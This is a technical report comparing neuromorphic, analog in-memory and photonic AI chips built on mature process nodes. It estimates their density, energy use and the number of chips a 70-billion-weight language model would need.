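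The other argument for older nodes applies to digital chips as well. A chip that works only when a spike or some other non-zero value arrives can skip the rest of the calculation, along with the memory reads. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, give the ideal gain as

f_sparse = f_dense / (1 − ρ)

where f is the throughput and ρ is the fraction of values that are zero. If three-quarters of them are zero, the chip runs four times as fast. GPUs struggle to exploit this because their threads work in lockstep on regular blocks of data.

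The formula doesn't include the process node, so a 130 nm chip gets the same multiple as a 3 nm one. But an event-driven chip on a newer node has both the fourfold gain and better transistors, so event-driven operation compensates for an old node only against rivals that can't use it.

### Making up for density with more chips

The simplest way to make up for low density is to use more silicon. Manchester's large SpiNNaker machine has 1,200 boards with 48 chips each and can simulate roughly a billion neurons, according to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024). Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it fits in a chassis the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. The Manchester machine has 50 times as many chips, and their total area equals about 83 wafers of 300 mm,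 compared with half a wafer for Hala Point's chips.

Eighty-three wafers is very few for a mature fab, so silicon area alone does not prevent such machines from being built. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has about 35,000 chips in eight racks, enough to simulate about five billion neurons at the chips' rated capacity. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, reports that Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey also simulates billions of neurons.

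However, extra chips also need boards, power supplies and links, and a message takes longer to travel between two chips than within one. Intel found that congestion on these links limited some applications on Pohoiki Springs, its earlier machine with 768 Loihi chips.

### What the machines have run

Most of the demonstrations are small. Researchers have used Loihi to control robot arms and drones, recognize odours and gestures, search databases and schedule trains. Intel says Loihi typically needed less than a watt for these tasks. SpiNNaker2 recognized hand gestures with 92% accuracy using 7,859 neurons, and Darwin3 classified the small CIFAR-10 images with 90% accuracy. These tasks are far from what people buy AI accelerators for, so the language-model results matter most.

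*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2 chips. The weights are essentially all −1, 0 or +1, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The model also carries forward a fixed-size memory of the text instead of looking back over every earlier word, so its speed doesn't depend on the text's length. The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip.

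The table compares it with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices, and with the H100, Nvidia's data-centre accelerator from 2022. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Each entry is the best result across several text lengths, with one user at a time.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
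| 24 Loihi 2 chips | 370 million weights | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 6,632 |
| H100 | The same model | 13.5 | 9.8 J | 84,600 |
| Jetson | Llama type, 400 million | 15.2 | 0.72 J | 3,153 |
| Jetson | Qwen2, 500 million | 15.4 | 0.79 J | 3,861 |

Loihi 2 beat the Jetson on both speed and energy, which is an achievement for a research chip. It also beat the H100 at generating text, but that result means much less. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take up 0.74 gigabytes, which the H100's memory can deliver in about 0.2 milliseconds, yet the H100 took 74 milliseconds per token. It must have spent nearly all of that time on something else, probably software overhead. It was also serving a single user, while data centres normally serve many at once. When the H100 processed many tokens together, as it does when reading a long text, it was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used about a quarter of the energy.

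The model was also weak. It averaged 39.6% on six standard tests, where random guessing would score about 33% and Qwen2 scored 51.1%. The team had not yet put the first and last layers, which convert between words and numbers, on the chips, and it expects the model to need 31 chips with those layers included. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 5,900 chips made with EUV, or about five Hala Points.

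Spreading the model over many chips also slowed it down and increased its energy use. Abreu and colleagues estimated 71.3 tokens a second and 0.059 joules per token for the full model, based on a test of one block on one chip. The real 24-chip system was 1.7 times slower than estimated and used seven times as much energy, although they expect further optimization to close much of the energy gap.

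Richter and colleagues have since trained a sparse version of this model, in which many values are zero, removing up to 76% of the arithmetic with little loss of quality. They project up to 37 times the throughput of a similar transformer (the standard design for language models) on a small GPU, at a sixteenth of the energy per token. They calculated these figures from the earlier Loihi 2 measurements, and nobody has yet run the sparse model on the chip.

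SpiNNaker2 is the better test of the bypass argument, because it needs neither EUV nor HBM. Each chip uses on-chip SRAM and a little LPDDR4, the kind of DRAM found in phones. Scholze and colleagues report that a small recurrent language model used 65 millijoules per inference on it, one-eighteenth of what it used on Nvidia's A100, but took eight times as long. Running full transformers on SpiNNaker2 is further off. *An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* (2025) describes software meant as a step towards that, and reports a trial on a dummy model.

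Scholze and colleagues also measured individual network layers, some of them from a transformer. With a small layer, the chip used a twentieth of the A100's energy but took nine times as long. With a large matrix multiplication, it took 720 times as long and used four times as much energy, mainly because the data had to come from the slow external DRAM.

Splitting a large model among many chips could keep the weights in SRAM. Software usually occupies one of the four memory banks in each core, which leaves about 15 megabytes per chip. At that capacity, 70 billion one-byte weights would need roughly 4,700 chips. The Dresden machine has more than seven times that many, but the software for running large workloads across it is still under development, so this estimate is theoretical for now.

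The total computing power is small in any case. Sparxity, the Dresden company that sells SpiNNaker2 systems and was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, says it has built 70,000 chips (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). The highest speed Scholze and colleagues measured for one chip was 4.56 TOPS with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, all 70,000 together would match the rated 8-bit performance of about 160 H100s. Sparxity's customers presumably buy the machines for sparse problems on which a GPU would waste most of its capacity, and on those problems the comparison would be more favorable to SpiNNaker2.

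For ordinary AI work, though, SpiNNaker2 uses silicon inefficiently. The A100, a 7 nm chip also made without EUV, is rated at about 17 times as many 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre, but it depends on HBM.

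## Analog memory arrays and the fabs that can make them

A digital chip such as SpiNNaker2 uses 48 SRAM transistors to store one 8-bit weight, plus separate circuits to multiply by it. An analog memory array can store the weight and do the multiplication in one or a few devices. That saving could make up for an older process node if the fab can add the right kind of memory to its logic process.

### How an array multiplies

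The array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. The row wires carry the input voltages, and by Ohm's law, each cell's current is the product of its input voltage and its weight. Each column wire carries the sum of its cells' currents, by Kirchhoff's current law, and a converter at the end of the column turns that sum into a digital number.

A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight a positive and a negative side and subtract one current from the other. Suppose a weight of 1 corresponds to 40 microsiemens (µS). A weight of 0.5 then takes 20 µS on the positive side, and a weight of −0.25 takes 10 µS on the negative side. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts produce currents of 4 and 1 microamps, a difference of 3 microamps. Dividing by 40 µS gives 0.075, which equals 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1.

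A 256 × 256 array performs 65,536 multiplications at once. Larger matrices span several arrays, and digital circuits add up the partial results. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that converting the analog sums to digital form can use more energy and area than the analog computation.

### Flash and the 28 nm barrier

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra, fully insulated gate. Charge trapped on this floating gate stays there without power and changes how well the transistor conducts. Ordinary flash storage needs only a few distinguishable levels per cell. The American start-up Mythic uses 256, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash*, so one cell can hold an 8-bit weight.

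Mythic built its first processors on a 40 nm process. The M1108 had 108 tiles, each with a flash array, converters, a small digital processor and some SRAM, and ran at up to 35 TOPS on about 4 W. In its announcement, carried by Design & Reuse, Mythic presented the mature process as a cost advantage. *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* describes a smaller, 76-tile version that reaches 25 TOPS and holds up to 80 million weights without external DRAM. An IEEE engineering talk, *Feed Your Mind*, gives the capacity as 79.69 million weights, which works out to one 1,024 × 1,024 array per tile.

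Mythic now sells its 25 TOPS chip as the M1 and says it draws 3 to 4 W. That is 6 to 8 TOPS per watt, four to five times the rated efficiency of Nvidia's A100, although one A100 is as fast as 25 M1s. Apart from its host computer, the M1 is a complete AI machine that needs no leading-edge logic, EUV or HBM. But Mythic designed it for cameras, robots and vehicles, which run networks far smaller than a large language model.

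Flash is hard to move to finer nodes because each cell is a transistor that the factory has to build in the silicon, among the logic transistors. This requires extra layers and heating steps, which the factory must add without damaging the logic transistors. Charging the floating gate also takes more than 10 volts, according to *Conductive Bridge Random Access Memory (CBRAM)*, while logic transistors at 28 nm run on about 1 volt. The programming circuits therefore need larger transistors with thicker insulation, which can't shrink with the rest of the chip because thin insulation would break down. From about 28 nm, foundries also changed the materials of the logic transistor's gate, and later the transistor's shape, which made the flash steps even harder to fit in.

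Some chipmakers have responded by switching to another type of memory. Ambiq's Apollo microcontrollers moved from flash in TSMC's 40 nm process to magnetic memory (MRAM) at 22 nm, as TechInsights' *TSMC 22ULL eMRAM Die removed from Ambiq Apollo4* shows.

The barrier isn't absolute, though. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) says that memBrain, a flash cell for analog computing, already works in 40 and 28 nm foundry processes and that the company plans a 22 nm version. It also says that all top ten foundries license the underlying SuperFlash memory. The top ten normally include China's SMIC and Hua Hong, so they presumably have the storage version but may not have the analog one.

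Mythic has chosen memBrain for its next generation of processors and hopes to reach 120 TOPS per watt, at least 14 times the M1's rating. Mythic describes one of them, Vanguard, due in 2027, as a pair of dies. GlobalFoundries makes the flash die, which has 30 million cells, at 28 nm, and TSMC makes the digital die on its 5 nm process, which uses EUV. Mythic wants Vanguard to run large language models, and apparently it didn't think a digital die on an old node would be good enough. Unlike the M1, Vanguard needs EUV, even though its analog core is still on a mature node.

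### Memory in the wiring layers

Resistive memory (RRAM) and phase-change memory interfere less with the logic transistors because their cells can sit in the wiring layers above. The factory adds these layers after finishing the transistors, at lower temperatures that the memory materials tolerate.

An RRAM cell is a thin insulator between two layers of metal. A voltage pulse moves atoms in the insulator to form a conducting filament, and partly dissolving the filament with another pulse gives intermediate conductances. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* lists this simple structure and its compatibility with existing logic processes among RRAM's advantages.

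A phase-change cell contains an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium (China is a leading producer of all three). A short, strong pulse of current melts a spot of the alloy, which freezes into a poorly conducting glass. A longer, weaker pulse lets the spot crystallize and conduct well.

**NeuRRAM**, a chip from Stanford, Tsinghua and other universities, shows that a chip's transistors and its analog memory can be made in different places. A foundry made the transistors and the first four metal layers in a standard 130 nm process, and the researchers then added the RRAM and the top wiring in a laboratory (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022, *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*). The chip has 48 arrays of 256 × 256 cells and uses two cells per weight, so it holds about 1.6 million weights. It classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and recognized 84.7%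 of spoken commands, about as well as software with 4-bit weights.

Programming is still a problem when the cells are in the wiring. The transistor that selects each NeuRRAM cell sits underneath it, and both this transistor and those in its driver circuits had to be a thick-insulation type rated for 5 volts, while the rest of the chip uses 1.8-volt transistors. Adding up the currents of many cells also takes large transistors at the edge of the array. Wan and colleagues avoided those by measuring the output wire's settled voltage instead of its current.

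They still expected a finer node to help, projecting that moving from 130 nm to 7 nm would reduce the product of the chip's energy use and computing time by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

**HERMES**, from IBM, took the same two-stage route at 14 nm, which is too new to count as a mature node but needs no EUV. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) started with foundry wafers that already had their transistors and added the memory and wiring at IBM's research site in Albany (*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*). The chip measures 12 by 12 mm and has 64 arrays of 256 × 256 weights, with four phase-change devices per weight. Programming a device can take 700 microamps, which only a fairly wide transistor can supply.

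HERMES classified 92.81% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. Its peak speed is 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS per watt, but the team ran all its experiments in a slower, more accurate mode, which reaches 16.1 TOPS at 2.48 TOPS per watt. That efficiency is only about 1.6 times the A100's rated figure.

These add-on memories are already available commercially. TSMC offers RRAM at nodes including 40 and 22 nm, and STMicroelectronics makes microcontrollers with phase-change memory at 28 nm. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) cites research processors at similar nodes, with phase-change memory at 40 nm, RRAM at 28 nm and MRAM at 22 nm.

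The newest commercial design uses a finer node than its 22 nm predecessor, which has already passed its silicon tests. In October 2026 the American start-up TetraMem sent the MLX300, a 12 nm RRAM processor for up to 64 million 4-bit weights, to the factory (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). TetraMem is aiming for at least 50 TOPS per watt on audio, vision and small language models.

### Arrays made of ordinary SRAM

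A fourth kind of array needs no special memory because it stores the bits of each weight in SRAM cells. Each cell has a small capacitor, which designers can form from the metal wiring. In the simplest version, a cell charges its capacitor only if its stored bit and the input bit are both 1. The chip then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their shared voltage shows how many were charged.

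Any logic foundry can make such an array. EnCharge uses this approach, and *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) describes its EN100 chip as targeting 200 TOPS at 8.25 W. But the cells are large, and Le Gallo and colleagues found in 2022 that existing designs couldn't hold more than 10 megabytes of weights in a reasonable chip area. Larger networks have to reload their weights from outside, so the system again depends on fast external memory.

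| Memory | What holds the weight | Where the factory adds it | Nodes used for computing arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Charge on a floating gate | Among the transistors | 40 and 28 nm, with 22 nm planned |
| RRAM | A filament in an insulator | In the wiring | 130, 28 and 22 nm, with 12 nm on the way |
| Phase-change | Crystal or glass in an alloy | In the wiring | 40 and 14 nm |
| SRAM with capacitors | Bits in ordinary memory cells | No special steps | Any logic node |

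### Peking University's equation solver

In October 2025 a team led by Zhong Sun of Peking University announced an RRAM chip that attracted headlines about beating Nvidia's GPUs. The chip takes a matrix A and a result b and finds the x for which Ax = b. The chips above do a different job, multiplying a known input x by A, which is the operation a neural network needs.

Ulmann and colleagues, including Sun, explain that amplifiers in such a circuit feed their output voltages back into the array until the array's currents exactly cancel the currents that represent b. The voltages at which the circuit settles are the solution.

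Solving Ax = b once in analog gives only an approximate answer, but the system can calculate how far Ax is from b, solve for a correction and repeat. It can also divide each number among several cells of about 4 bits, so no single cell has to be very precise. TMTPost's *Chinese Researchers Achieve High-Precision, Scalable Analog Computing Chip Rivaling Digital Accuracy* (2025) reports that the chip is as accurate as digital computing.

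According to Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), the existing device already beats leading GPUs at solving medium-sized matrix equations, but reaching 1,000 times the throughput of a top digital processor depends on future improvements. The team used the device to detect wireless signals.

A faster equation solver would do little for a language model answering questions, because the model does this by multiplying. Training might benefit more, because some training methods use matrix inverses to choose better weight updates. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes a phase-change chip that is also specialized. It runs networks that model systems changing over time, for uses such as medical imaging.

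### How many chips a language model would need

HERMES holds 64 × 256 × 256 = 4,194,304 weights, so a language model with 70 billion weights would fill about 16,700 HERMES chips. The table gives the same calculation for the other chips, including the MLX300, which has the largest capacity of the RRAM designs described here.

| Chip | Node | Weights per chip | Precision of a weight | Chips for 70 billion weights |
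|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM (2022) | 130 nm | 1.6 million | About 4 bits | 44,500 |
| HERMES (2022) | 14 nm | 4.2 million | 3 to 4 bits | 16,700 |
| TetraMem MLX300 (2026) | 12 nm | 64 million | 4 bits | 1,100 |
| Mythic M1076 | 40 nm | 79.7 million | 8 bits | 880 |

The 40 nm chip needs the fewest, so the process node doesn't determine the result. Mythic stores 8 bits in one flash transistor, while HERMES uses four devices for a weight accurate to 3 or 4 bits. If TetraMem split 8-bit weights between two 4-bit cells, its number would double to about 2,200. The MLX300's capacity is a design figure, not a measurement.

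All four numbers are minimums because a network's layers rarely fill the arrays exactly. One small image classifier took up all 48 of NeuRRAM's arrays but on average used less than a fifth of each. The large matrices of a language model would waste less space. The numbers also exclude the memory a model needs for the text it is processing.

Silicon area is not the obstacle, since the HERMES chips would cover about 34 wafers of 300 mm and the Mythic chips fewer than four, even if each Mythic die filled its 19 by 15.5 mm package. SpiNNaker2, a digital chip on a newer 22 nm process, would need nearly seven wafers to hold the same model in its SRAM. Mythic's chips therefore store weights at almost twice the density or better, which is good evidence that an analog core can store weights more densely than a digital one made with similar tools.

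Getting 880 chips to work together would be much harder. Each layer has to wait for the previous one, so with a single user nearly all the chips would be idle at any moment. The system would have to serve many users at once to approach its rated speed. The published tests were far smaller. The largest network on NeuRRAM had about 280,000 weights, and the largest on HERMES had 4.1 million.

### Why a mature node doesn't mean an easy process

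An analog memory cell has to hold an intermediate value accurately, whereas digital memory only has to distinguish a few widely separated levels. Making the analog cell on an older lithography machine does not guarantee that accuracy.

**Variability** starts with writing the weights. NeuRRAM's programmer sends a pulse, reads the cell and repeats until the conductance is close enough to its target, which took 8.5 pulses on average. About 99% of the cells reached their target within the allowed number of attempts, but most then shifted within a second. The typical shift was 2.8 µS on a scale that ran up to 40 µS, and three rounds of reprogramming reduced it to about 2 µS.

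Wan and colleagues dealt with the remaining error by adding similar noise during training, which raised an image classifier's accuracy under noisy conditions from 25% to 86%. Designers can also change the cell, though this usually makes it larger. *OTTER* (2026), for example, presents a 28 nm RRAM cell that uses two transistors instead of one to improve reliability.

**Drift** is a particular problem for phase-change memory. Le Gallo and colleagues give the conductance at time t as

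G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^−ν

where t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν differs slightly from device to device. With ν = 0.05, for example, a cell loses 43% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming. A neighbour with ν = 0.06 loses 49%. HERMES can multiply all of an array's results by a common factor to correct the average loss, but the differences between cells remain and grow with time.

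**Endurance**, the number of times a cell can be rewritten, matters much more for training than for running a finished model. Microchip rates its analog flash cell at 100,000 cycles. Loading a new model every day would take over 270 years to reach that limit, but a training run that rewrote every weight at every step would reach it in 100,000 steps.

**Yield** looks good on the published chips. More than 99% of the cells worked in 63 of HERMES's 64 arrays, and 98.4% in the other. Those figures come from a single chip, and IBM had tested the wafers to choose which dies to package, so they don't show how many good chips a factory would get from an ordinary production run.

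Mythic responds to such doubts by saying that its technology is already mature, that its cells use standard materials, and that 150 billion units have shipped. Nearly all of those units presumably stored ordinary program code and data, which is much easier than holding one of 256 levels. Microchip's promise of ten years' data retention is more relevant, because it applies to the analog cell itself.

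Researchers also disagree about how much individual tuning each chip needs. Ulmann and colleagues argue that the weights of a trained network can't simply be copied from one analog system to another, because every chip has its own errors. They think the network needs at least some tuning on the hardware that will run it, and possibly periodic recalibration as the weights drift.

HERMES is a partial counterexample. IBM calibrated its converters once, trained the networks with artificial noise, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on images without tuning the networks to the chip. NeuRRAM's 20-layer image network was initially 3.4 points less accurate than the software version. The team recovered 2 of those points by retraining the later layers on the chip's actual outputs. Wan and colleagues found that some errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a language model with 80 layers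 could well need more tuning than either chip did. A data centre would then have to repeat that work for every copy of the model, across hundreds or thousands of chips.

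## Physical limits on the size and density of optical and analog devices

Optical devices can't be made as small as analog memory cells, which can be almost as small as a factory can reliably print. A chip's speed depends on how many multipliers it holds and how often each one works. A photonic chip fits fewer multipliers in the same area, so each one has to work more often to match the speed of a chip with smaller parts.

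### Why optical devices stay large

The wavelength of 1.55-micrometre (µm) infrared light shortens to about 0.45 µm inside silicon. In a silicon channel much narrower than half that wavelength, most of the wave travels outside the silicon and leaks into neighbouring parts. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the density of modern transistors as about 10 billion per square centimetre and note that this diffraction limit makes photonic components orders of magnitude larger than transistors.

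The wavelength limits a device's width, but its length depends mostly on how weakly electricity affects light. To go from bright to dark, a Mach–Zehnder interferometer has to delay one of its two waves by half a wavelength, which takes a length of

L = λ / (2Δn)

where Δn is the change in the material's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. Doped silicon usually manages a Δn of less than 0.001, so the arm has to be at least 0.8 mm long. Heating silicon by 50 °C changes the index by about 0.009, which shortens the arm to under 0.1 mm, but heaters take microseconds to settle. Finer lithography helps with neither.

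A microring is small because light circles it many times, so a short path has a large effect. An electro-absorption modulator is also short because it only has to absorb light, not delay it.

Most of the optical areas in the table come from *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025). The electro-absorption figure is a rough estimate for a germanium-silicon device about 40 µm long. The digital figures assume 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplier and its adder, at the average transistor density of IBM's 28 nm TrueNorth and Nvidia's H100.

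| Device | Approximate area |
|---|---|
| Mach–Zehnder modulator, fast | 40,000 µm² |
| Mach–Zehnder phase shifter with heater | 2,000 µm² |
| Microring with electrodes | 900 µm² |
| Phase-change cell on a waveguide | 500 µm² |
| Electro-absorption modulator, without contact pads | 400 µm² |
| Digital multiplier, 28 nm | 240 µm² |
| Digital multiplier, H100's 5 nm-class process | 30 µm² |

The smallest optical devices are only about twice the size of a digital multiplier made on a 28 nm process, and light can pass through them much more often than a digital circuit can multiply. Fast modulators, which a chip needs if its weights change often, compare much less favorably.

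Unlike optical devices, electrical analog devices are limited by random mismatch between neighbouring transistors. This mismatch is inversely proportional to the square root of the transistors' area, so each extra bit of accuracy takes about four times the area. A finer process doesn't remove this area requirement, but electrical analog devices start out much smaller than optical ones.

### What limits the size of the matrix

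A photonic core needs N² weights for an N × N matrix, and enough light has to get through them. Each 10 decibels (dB) of loss cuts the light's power by a factor of ten. According to Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, each interferometer stage loses 0.2 to 0.5 dB, and splitting a beam 16 ways loses another 12 dB. They give the loss inside a 16 × 16 mesh of interferometers as 6.5 dB, for a total of 18.5 dB. A chip without optical amplifiers can tolerate a loss of about 15 to 20 dB, so they recommend joining many 4 × 4 units instead.

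That seems too pessimistic, since Lightmatter presented a 64 × 64 mesh in 2020. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that meshes larger than 100 × 100 are feasible with low-loss parts. They give the fraction of light that gets from one input to one output as

α = (1/N) × s^(N+1)

where s is the fraction that survives each splitter. With a loss of 0.23 dB per splitter and N = 100, about one part in 21,000 gets through. Raising the loss to 0.3 dB, the value they use for phase-change devices, cuts that by another factor of five. A photonic crossbar, which splits every input evenly among all the outputs, transmits 1/N², and the laser power per input has to grow as N^1.5.

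Crosstalk is the main limit for microrings. Each ring acts on one wavelength, and its resonance must be about ten times as wide as the signal to avoid distorting it. The resonances repeat, typically about every 1 terahertz of optical frequency, so all the channels have to fit inside that range. That allows about 100 channels at 1 billion samples a second, but only ten at 10 billion.

*Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) estimates 4.85 TOPS per square millimetre for a 48 × 48 microring design at 10 GHz. If the same spacing rule applies to its rings, the design needs 4.8 THz of bandwidth, more than the 4 THz C-band that most optical equipment uses. *Scaling Photonic Tensor Cores with Unary and Homodyne Designs* (2026) compares five microring designs and finds that the one with the most multipliers avoids the spacing problem by summing light through interference.

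Heaters draw power even when the weights don't change. The 16,384 phase shifters in a 128 × 128 mesh would use 410 W at 25 milliwatts each, and the core would deliver 16 TOPS at Envise's speed. Ring heaters need only about 2 milliwatts each. Phase-change devices need no power to hold their weights, but Jahannia and colleagues put their endurance at only 1 million to 100 million rewrites.

**Die size** also limits how large a matrix one chip can hold. A standard lithography machine exposes at most 26 × 33 mm at once, or 858 mm². That area fits a 146 × 146 matrix of fast modulators or about 976 × 976 microrings, although crosstalk limits microrings to a smaller matrix. Large language models use matrices thousands of entries wide, so any of these cores would have to process them in pieces.

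### The density of the largest processor

The four cores of Lightmatter's Envise hold 65,536 multipliers, which run at 0.5 GHz. By the exact dimensions Dumé gives, the cores cover 1,398 mm² in total, which gives 47 multipliers per square millimetre.

The table compares Envise with IBM's phase-change chip HERMES and two Nvidia accelerators. The figures for Nvidia use rated 8-bit speeds and whole-die areas, and the figures for Envise leave out its separate control dies.

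| Chip | Multipliers per mm² | Passes per second | TOPS per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envise, photonic dies only | 47 | 500 million | 0.047 |
| HERMES, 14 nm | 29,000 | 7.5 million | 0.44 |
| A100, 7 nm without EUV | 270 | 1.4 billion | 0.76 |
| H100, 5 nm-class with EUV | 660 | 1.8 billion | 2.4 |

The H100 does about 52 times as many operations per square millimetre as Envise, because it has 14 times the multiplier density and nearly four times the clock rate. Nvidia's newer B200 delivers about 2.7 TOPS per square millimetre on two dies close to the maximum size. Even the A100, which needed no EUV, does 16 times as many operations per square millimetre as Envise.

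HERMES stores its weights very densely but uses them slowly, which is the opposite of Envise's problem. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give its compute density as 1.55 TOPS/mm², but dividing its peak speed by the full 144 mm² chip area gives only 0.44 TOPS/mm². The higher figure presumably counts only the area of the cores.

Envise is so sparse because of its circuit design, not the wavelength of light. Each multiplier takes up about 21,000 µm², more than 20 times the area of a microring. Envise broadcasts its inputs as light but applies the weights and adds up the results electronically. Each multiplier therefore needs its own light detectors and weighting circuit, which take up a lot of space, but the design avoids much of the optical loss.

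Lightmatter's team thinks the design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single die. At the same speed, a maximum-size die would then reach 0.31 TOPS per square millimetre, still less than half the A100's density.

Other designs do better in theory. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the upper limits at 0.5 TOPS per square millimetre for microrings, 2 for crossbars and 10 for interferometer meshes, so physics doesn't rule out matching a GPU. However, meshes suit only weights that seldom change. Zhu and colleagues note that calculating the settings for even a 12 × 12 mesh can take 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A transformer also multiplies pairs of matrices it has just computed, and a mesh can't reload quickly enough for that.

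### Ways around the size limit

The most direct way to raise compute density is to run the clock faster, and researchers have measured fast clocks on real chips. The lithium niobate core built by Lin and colleagues can update its weights at 60 GHz, more than 30 times the H100's clock rate. At that speed a multiplier delivers 0.12 TOPS, so it has to fit within 0.05 mm² to match the H100's density. A compact fast modulator alone takes up about 0.04 mm², which leaves almost no room for the electronics. Matching the A100's density is easier because it allows about 0.16 mm² per multiplier. Zhu and colleagues find that energy efficiency improves less and less as the clock speeds up, because the driver and readout circuits use more power.

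Many wavelengths can share one modulator, so each modulator can do several multiplications at once. Lightmatter says this could make its own design much denser. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (Pappas, Prapas and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, which uses an arrayed-waveguide grating router, a passive device that sends each wavelength from each input to a different output. With 16 wavelengths, 16 router outputs and a 16-way split after each output, there are 4,096 paths. At 32 billion symbols a second, the throughput is 2 × 4,096 × 32 billion operations a second, or 262 TOPS.

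The team tested those paths one at a time, using one weight modulator and moving a single input modulator from path to path, then added up the products in software. One path at 32 billion symbols a second performs 0.064 TOPS. The parts were separate components connected by optical fibre, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of density on a chip. The system correctly classified about 92% of 256 handwritten digits, although software ran the first three layers of the network.

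A chip version would need only 272 modulators but 4,096 receivers. At 0.09 mm² each, the typical size of a detector and its amplifier, the receivers alone would cover about 370 mm². That would limit the density to about 0.7 TOPS per mm², close to the A100's but at much lower precision.

Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, put the measured precision at only 1.7 bits, or 3.5 bits by the looser convention common in analog computing. They also show that wavelengths and speed compete for the same optical spectrum. A faster signal spreads over a wider band, so neighbouring channels start to overlap. For the C-band, they calculate

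| Effective precision | Maximum wavelengths × symbol rate |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.35 THz |
| 4 bits | 1.06 THz |
| 8 bits | 0.79 THz |

Pappas and colleagues project 3,277 TOPS for a larger version with 32 wavelengths at 50 billion symbols a second. That would take 1.6 THz of bandwidth, which is over the limit even for 2-bit precision. A wider band would help, but Morison and colleagues find that weak optical amplifiers usually limit these machines before crosstalk does. In their model, a machine limited to 1 kilowatt reaches 2,200 TOPS at 2 bits and 950 at 4 bits. Nvidia's B300 uses about the same power and is rated at 13,500 TOPS in a 4-bit format.

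**Time multiplexing** lets a small array process a large matrix in slices while a slow detector adds up the results. *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Bente and colleagues, 2022) proposes a 16 × 64 array that works like one with 16,000 × 64 weights. It projects that a 51 mm² array with 100 GHz modulators and 11 groups of wavelengths would reach 225 TOPS, or 4.4 TOPS per square millimetre.

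The experiment was much simpler. A detector added up four pulses of two wavelengths, with a standard deviation of 1.1%. Time multiplexing itself doesn't make the multipliers faster, so the projected speed comes from the modulators and the wavelengths. The chip would also have to load about 10 trillion new weights a second on average, which moves much of the problem to its memory.

Free-space optics avoids the crowding by sending light through a panel rather than along the surface of a chip. If Microsoft's analog optical computer did the theoretically possible four million multiplications at a time instead of 256, it would reach 400 TOPS at its present speed. Such panels change their pixels slowly, so a 70-billion-weight language model would need about 17,500 of them to avoid constant reloading.

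### Neurophos and the much smaller modulator

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, wants to shrink the optical device itself. Its modulators are tiny resonators arranged in a metasurface, a flat array of structures smaller than the wavelength of the light they control. Yole Group's *Can metamaterials revolutionize optical computing* says they are 8,000 times smaller than the standard Mach–Zehnder devices foundries offer. Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors* reports a 1,000 × 1,000 core of about 25 mm² running at 56 GHz.

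Those figures allow 25 µm² per weight, or a square 5 µm wide. This width is about three times the wavelength of infrared light, so the claimed size doesn't violate the diffraction limit. The factor of 8,000 implies a comparison with a large modulator of about 0.2 mm². The improvement over the heater-tuned phase shifter in the table above is about 80 times.

The speed is harder to achieve. A resonator traps light, which strengthens the effect of a small change in the material, but trapping the light for too long blurs a fast signal. If the resonance has to be ten times as wide as a 56 GHz signal, as with microrings, the refractive index has to change by about 0.01, which is at least ten times the change doped silicon modulators usually achieve.

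If the core worked as described, it would perform 112,000 TOPS, or about 4,500 per square millimetre. The converters and amplifiers for its 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would take up 310 mm², more than 12 times the area of the core, at the sizes Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assumed in 2025 for 10 GHz electronics. Even with that area included, the density would be over 100 times the H100's.

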